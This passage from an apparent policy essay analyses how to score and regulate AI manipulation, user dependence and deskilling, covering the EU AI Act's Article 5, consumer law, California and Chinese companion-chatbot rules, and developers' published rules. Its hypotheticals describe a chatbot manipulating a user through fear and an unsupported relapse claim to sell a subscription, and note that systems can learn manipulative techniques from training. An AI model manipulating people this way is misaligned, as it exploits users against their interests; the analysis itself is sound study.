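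Cumulative impact by definition includes the action's own impact, so a scorer who adds an app's direct and indirect effects to its cumulative impact counts those effects twice. Double counting can also happen across products. If ten apps each reduce a user's skill by 3 units, the cumulative loss is 30. If the assessor of each app reports the full 30 and a regulator adds up the ten reports, the total is 300 instead of 30.

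To score deskilling, an assessor has to decide why the lost skill matters. Suppose the assessor gives 5 units of harm to a radiologist's loss of skill and 100 to the tumours she then misses. If the skill mattered only because it found tumours, the total is 100, because an instrumental harm adds no badness of its own. If losing the skill was also bad in itself for the radiologist, as a perfectionist might say, the total is 105, and one entry should name the radiologist as the person harmed and the other her patients. The assessor can check whether the loss deserves its own entry by asking whether it would still be bad if she had retired before missing any tumours.

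### Adding up, or ruling out

All these sums assume that enough benefit can make up for manipulation. Some people reject this and treat the ban on manipulating people as a *constraint*, a limit on what a developer may do in pursuit of good results. An assessor who takes this view excludes manipulative designs before comparing the rest.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose the developer of the shopping app is choosing between its present design and an honest one, and that the benefits are also measured in units.

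| | Manipulative design | Honest design |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | 50,000 | 12,000 |
| **Downstream harm** | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| **Intrinsic harm, if *w* = 2** | 20,000 | 0 |
| **Net benefit** | 10,000 | 8,000 |

Adding up the benefits and harms narrowly favours the manipulative design, but would favour the honest one if *w* were above 2.2. Someone who treats avoiding manipulation as a constraint chooses the honest design whatever *w* is, so she doesn't need to estimate it. She also doesn't have to believe that manipulation is harmful in itself, since a constraint can rest on what the developer owes its users. And she is harder to fool, because no claimed benefit would make her accept a manipulative design, whereas a developer can always change the total by claiming a few thousand more units of benefit.

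However, the method depends heavily on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers haven't settled. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the judging model detected manipulative cues in 1.9 per cent of replies even when the chatbot's only goal was to help, so a constraint with no tolerance for error might rule out every chatbot. Allowing a small rate of manipulation would avoid that, but choosing the rate raises much the same question as choosing *w*. An absolute constraint would also forbid a single misleading message that saved someone's life. Many people would want the constraint to allow exceptions when enough is at stake, which again requires choosing a number.

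Using both approaches can also count the same harm twice. If an assessor has already excluded a design because it takes away people's control over their decisions, she shouldn't also add *w* to its score for that reason and report two separate objections. She can report both if the constraint is based on the developer's duty to its users and *w* is based on how the users' lives went.

The better approach seems to depend on whether an honest design would do nearly as well. For the shopping app, the constraint gives up 12,000 units of net benefit if *w* is 1, 2,000 if *w* is 2, and nothing if *w* is 2.2 or more. In return, the assessor doesn't have to rely on *w*, which nobody can measure. Ruth's developer might say that honest odds would never have got her to quit, but it would first have to show that it had tried the honest version. If the claim were true, a constraint would have left her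 smoking, and an assessor would need to weigh the years of better health against the manipulation.

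## Rules against the behaviour and rules that require proof of harm

Lawmakers and AI developers also have to decide whether to forbid manipulation outright or only when it is harmful. A *conduct rule* forbids a behaviour whether or not it causes harm, like a speed limit, which a driver can break on an empty road. A *harm rule* applies only if the behaviour caused harm or was likely to, as when the law punishes a driver for injuring a cyclist. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses a harm rule to ban some manipulation by AI systems.

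### The four conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

Article 5 of the Act lists the practices that it bans altogether. The ban on manipulation comes first, in Article 5(1)(a), and has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

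1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
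4. The result is significant harm to her, to another person or to a group, or such harm is reasonably likely.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Although the second condition says "purposefully", the European Commission thinks a system can meet it without any human intending it to, for example because the system learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from the way people rated its answers. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. This makes the Act's idea of manipulation closer to El-Sayed and colleagues' definition than to the hidden-influence account. Ruth's chatbot would probably meet the condition, because one of the Commission's examples is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to a person's data or exploits their vulnerabilities. Manipulation that is "merely incidental"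 doesn't count if the provider has taken suitable precautions, but it may be hard to tell an incidental effect from a technique that the system has learned.

The third condition requires a substantial effect on behaviour, but authorities don't have to prove that anyone changed her mind. They only have to show that the technique was capable of distorting her decision, so the rule also covers some failed attempts. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the group the system targets. When the manipulation is personalised, they may consider a particular individual instead. This matters for Ruth, because messages about her children might have little effect on the average smoker.

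The words "would not otherwise have taken" raise the problem of pre-emption again. Read literally, the third condition is not met in Tom's case, because the rival shopping app would have got him to buy the same gadget anyway. A court could avoid this result by asking what he would have done if nobody had manipulated him. It would have good reason to, since the literal reading makes the ban weakest in the markets with the most manipulation.

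### How the harm condition changed

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 would have banned only subliminal techniques that caused or were likely to cause "physical or psychological harm". In *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), the European consumer organisation BEUC asked lawmakers to add economic harm. *Identifying harm in manipulative artificial intelligence practices* argued that if lawmakers kept a harm requirement at all, they should include financial losses and consider harms to groups. Others thought the ban already went too far. Grady (2022), in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, called fears of AI mind control unfounded and warned that the ban would hold back legitimate uses of AI.

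In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques, and to systems that distort behaviour without having that as their objective. The final text includes both changes, drops the words "physical or psychological", and mentions harm to groups. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the result as broader than the original, which is true of the techniques and the kinds of harm. But the harm must now be "significant", a word that wasn't in the 2021 proposal. Tom's loss of 100 dollars fell outside the proposal because it was neither physical nor psychological, and it probably falls outside the final text because it is too small.

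The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main kinds. To decide whether harm is significant, authorities should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, and how it combines with other harms. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally not significant. The Commission pays special attention to psychological harm because it can build up unnoticed, and admits that it is harder to measure. One example is a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicide.

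Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also refers to harms that accumulate over time. This partly answers an objection to the 2021 proposal. In the Dutch Rathenau Instituut's *AI and manipulation*, the policy analyst Tjerk Timan said that most harm from manipulation is long-term and cumulative, and that individuals would struggle to prove that a hidden algorithm had damaged them. Under the final Act, Ruth could complain to an authority and leave the investigation to it. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that national authorities and the EU's AI Office share this work and now have a complaint tool. The authorities would still need evidence that significant harm was at least likely. A trial like Kirk and colleagues' wouldn't provide it, because it found growing attachment but no measurable loss of well-being after a month.

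It is also unclear whether many small losses can add up to a significant one. According to the guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant, but the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant in each case". If an app manipulates a million people into wasting five euros each, the ban might apply because so many people are affected, or it might not because each person loses so little.

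The Commission says that the ban is meant to protect people's autonomy as well as their well-being, and to stop AI systems from reducing them to "mere tools". That sounds like Kant, but the Commission's list of harms doesn't include lost autonomy. The third condition already requires an impaired decision, so the fourth, significant harm, would add almost nothing if lost autonomy were enough to meet it. That would be a strange reading of the law, though someone who believes that manipulation is intrinsically harmful might argue for it. Lawmakers seem to have treated lost autonomy as a reason for the ban, but not as enough to trigger it.

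A rule that requires proof of harm can still cover intrinsic harms as well as instrumental ones. Severe dread or depression can meet Article 5's harm requirement, and both are bad in themselves on any theory of well-being.

### One chatbot under two laws

The guidelines include a case much like Ruth's, in which a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, causing some of them stress and discomfort. The European Commission concludes that the ban doesn't cover this chatbot, because the discomfort is temporary, unavoidable and outweighed by the health benefits. So it judges harm overall and doesn't count a *pro tanto* harm that is outweighed. But Ruth's bad nights may have been avoidable, since accurate odds might have persuaded her as they persuaded Joan. The Commission also assumes that the chatbot has no hidden purpose beyond promoting healthy habits, so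 its answer could change if the messages were also meant to make Ruth need the app.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a business's practice towards consumers can be unfair if it is likely to distort an average consumer's decision about a purchase. The AI Act takes much of its third condition from this directive, including the phrase about impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, but the directive has no equivalent of the fourth condition. The Court of Justice has held that authorities don't have to show that a practice changed anyone's behaviour, and that even accurate information can be misleading if a business presents it in a way that distorts the decision.

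The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very short time. Authorities don't have to consider how consumers would react to these practices.

Suppose that a year after Ruth quits, her chatbot starts selling a premium plan for 15 euros a month. Late one evening, it tells her that people like her usually relapse without the plan, and asks who will look after her children if she relapses. The developer has no evidence for the claim about relapse. Ruth subscribes and pays 180 euros over the next year. She quite likes the plan, but she wouldn't have bought it if the chatbot had described it honestly.

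| | **AI Act, Article 5(1)(a)** | **Unfair Commercial Practices Directive** |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the law cover the developer?** | Yes, as the provider of an AI system | Yes, as a business selling to a consumer |
| **Is the technique of the right kind?** | Probably, because the message exploits her fear and makes an unsupported claim | Probably, for the same reasons |
| **Is it likely to distort her decision?** | Yes | Yes |
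| **Is significant harm needed?** | Yes, and 180 euros and one bad evening probably isn't enough | No |
| **Likely result** | Not banned | Banned |

If Ruth were poor and the payments put her into debt, the AI Act might apply as well. Article 5(1)(b) might also apply. It separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it too requires significant harm.

The AI Act is stricter than the directive in some cases. Suppose the chatbot manipulated Ruth into giving up a treatment she needed, without trying to sell her anything. The directive covers only decisions connected with a product, such as whether to buy it, pay for it or keep it. The AI Act covers any decision, so it could apply if giving up the treatment was likely to seriously harm her health. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive counts continuing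 to use a service as a covered decision. Manipulating Ruth into staying on the app could therefore breach the directive even if the app were free.

Under the directive, consumers harmed by an unfair practice have a right to remedies such as compensation. Ruth's losses would therefore affect what she could claim, but not whether the developer had broken the law.

The directive exists mainly to protect consumers' economic interests, which is an instrumental aim, but no one has to prove an economic loss. The AI Act aims to protect autonomy, which many people value for its own sake, but its ban on manipulation applies only if further harm is likely. So we can't tell from whether a rule requires harm if lawmakers thought manipulation was bad in itself.

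### Laws aimed at dependence

Rules against companies distorting people's decisions don't work well for dependence, because a person who talks to a companion app every night may never have decided to depend on it. Lawmakers have therefore tried to regulate the features and habits that may lead to dependence.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. They must also remind users they know are children to take a break at least every three hours. An operator that omits the reminder or the procedure breaks the law, whether or not anyone is harmed.

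Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, notes that people can sue under SB 243 without waiting for a regulator. They must, however, have suffered an actual injury because of the violation. The law therefore regulates companies' conduct but requires people who sue to prove harm. An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed that requirement, so a company can follow the final law while designing a chatbot that makes adults dependent on it.

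China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, deal with dependence more directly. The draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce dependence. Providers would also have to assess how dependent users were, intervene in cases of addiction, and remind people to stop after two hours of continuous use. The ban on these design goals is a conduct rule, but it depends on the company's intent. A company that wanted only to increase the time people spent on its app could say that dependence was a side effect. The two-hour reminder is much easier to check, but it applies equally to someone who is enjoying the evening and someone who can't stop.

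In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act. Article 14 would bar AI companions and general chatbots accessible to minors from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The rule wouldn't require proof that the dependence made a child lonelier or less happy. It would aim to prevent dependence itself, either because dependence is bad for children or because it so often leads to something bad.

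Roeingh doubts that providers can predict where attachment turns into dependence. A companion chatbot might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say that it missed her and promise always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but together they could lead her to rely on it instead of on other people. A 10-year-old may also respond differently from a 17-year-old. The proposal would also stop chatbots from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations. That rule is much clearer, but a chatbot that forgot that a child had been suicidal the night before could miss the danger the next day, so the proposal makes an exception for safety.

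Adults would get weaker protection under the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add nearly twenty specific duties. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* says it keeps the directive's main principles and adds rules on manipulative interfaces and addictive design. The Act is still a proposal, and *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well it would protect people who deal with AI agents.

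The proposal would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that several members of the European Parliament want it to go further. One of them, Kathleen Van Brempt, objects that an off switch leaves the responsibility with users, although the apps are designed to undermine their choice. The people who most need the switch may be the least likely to use it, which resembles the problem with asking dependent people whether they endorse their dependence. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly turns them on. People who want the features would then only have to change a setting.

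None of these laws is aimed at skill loss in adults. The AI Act comes closest, with a duty to help people who oversee high-risk systems stay aware that they may rely too much on those systems. This duty won't apply to most high-risk systems until December 2027.

### What developers forbid

Developers' own rules also include both kinds. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should think and behave, contains a conduct rule against manipulation. Claude may try to change people's minds with evidence and arguments, or by appealing to their emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, even if nobody is harmed. Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing her, or would expect her to be upset if she found out. Ruth's late-night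 messages would probably fail this test.

The rule is less strict for the companies that build products with Claude. The constitution bars them from having Claude manipulate users *against their interests*, for example through false urgency. Ruth's developer could argue that stopping smoking was in her interests. Even if so, Claude's own standards of honesty seem to rule out the messages.

Anthropic's rule on reliance is close to the reflective-endorsement test. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn how, but should act differently if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to. The reliance rule is one of the few that deal with deskilling, and it depends on what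 the user wants, as a desire theorist would recommend.

When someone asks Claude to help manipulate a third person, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the likely harms and benefits. The constitution treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm it makes easier for someone else to cause. That is a reasonable view about responsibility, but it doesn't mean the harm is any less bad for the person who suffers it.

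OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. Its 2025 versions forbid the company's models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users, including through psychological manipulation or concealing relevant facts. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages language likely to increase people's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. A reply can break these rules even if there is no evidence that it hurt anyone.

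OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it needs before releasing a model. The first version, from 2023, included persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, in a revision that concentrated on severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In effect, it replaced a threshold based on large-scale danger with rules about behaviour and use. These rules could protect ordinary users better, because a chatbot that manipulates a few thousand people would never reach such a threshold. But the Model Spec can't hold back a release as the framework could, because it only describes how a model should behave.

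In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably be expected to result. The company doesn't have to wait for the harm to happen, but a model that often tries to manipulate people and fails wouldn't reach the level. Akbulut and colleagues at the company hold that all manipulation involves a process harm, which supports a rule against the behaviour itself, while the company's threshold is based on outcomes. The two are compatible if the threshold is meant only to identify the most dangerous models, and not to define what is acceptable in the others.

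Developers can change all these documents whenever they like, and training a model to follow a rule doesn't guarantee that it will. Ruth couldn't sue OpenAI merely because a model had ignored the Model Spec.

### When proof of harm is worth requiring

To enforce a harm rule, an authority has to connect the technique to a decision and the decision to a harm. The second connection is often harder to prove. If Ruth is depressed, she may have been depressed beforehand, or the cause may be trouble at work. A company also usually knows more than the authority about what its users did, and some harms take years to appear. The authority can instead show that harm is likely, but that requires studies of similar products, and few of those last longer than a month.

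A rule against the behaviour avoids much of the work of proving harm because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, a model's behaviour is what researchers can measure reliably before its release. But the rule needs a definition of manipulation that people can apply, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. A broad rule might stop a chatbot from giving a smoker a frightening but accurate warning about her children. It might also lead developers to make every answer so bland that nobody reads it. Companies can comply with a narrow rule and still use manipulative techniques that it doesn't mention.

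Article 5 bans systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, apart from medical and safety uses, without requiring anyone to show that a worker or pupil suffered. New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material don't require proof of harm either, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes them. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that these started to apply on 2 December 2026. EU lawmakers evidently will ban conduct without proof of harm when they can define it fairly precisely and expect it to do serious damage. Manipulation is harder to define, and the harm requirement keeps the ban on it from covering ordinary advertising and therapy.

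Someone who thinks manipulation is bad only because of its results can still prefer a conduct rule. Suppose a conduct rule would block 100 designs, of which 30 would each do 10 units of harm and 70 would each do 2 units of good. The rule would prevent 300 units of harm and give up 140 units of good, a net gain of 160. If the authorities could prove harm in only a third of the harmful cases, a harm rule would prevent 100 units of harm and give up no good, a net gain 60 units smaller than the conduct rule's.

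With only 20 harmful designs, the conduct rule gains 200 − 160 = 40 units, less than the harm rule's gain of about 67. The two rules gain the same amount when about 23 of the 100 designs are harmful. If all 100 designs are manipulative, and manipulation adds an intrinsic harm of 1 unit per design, that number falls to 12. The intrinsic view therefore strengthens the case for a conduct rule, though the case may already be strong enough without it.

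This reasoning suggests conduct rules for tactics that are easy to identify and rarely do any good, such as inventing evidence, faking a deadline or pretending to be human. Emotional appeals are often honest and useful, so it seems better for rules on them to require some evidence of distorted decisions or likely harm. Rules on dependence could begin with features users don't need, such as messages that make them feel guilty for leaving. The penalty for breaking any of these rules could still rise with the harm done.

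Deskilling needs different treatment because the AI is usually just doing what the user asked, and a rule against that would also forbid calculators. Where other people's safety depends on a skill, a hospital could instead require its endoscopists to do some colonoscopies without AI and check how many growths they find. Those patients might miss the benefit of the AI, so the hospital would need reason to think that the requirement prevents more harm than it causes.
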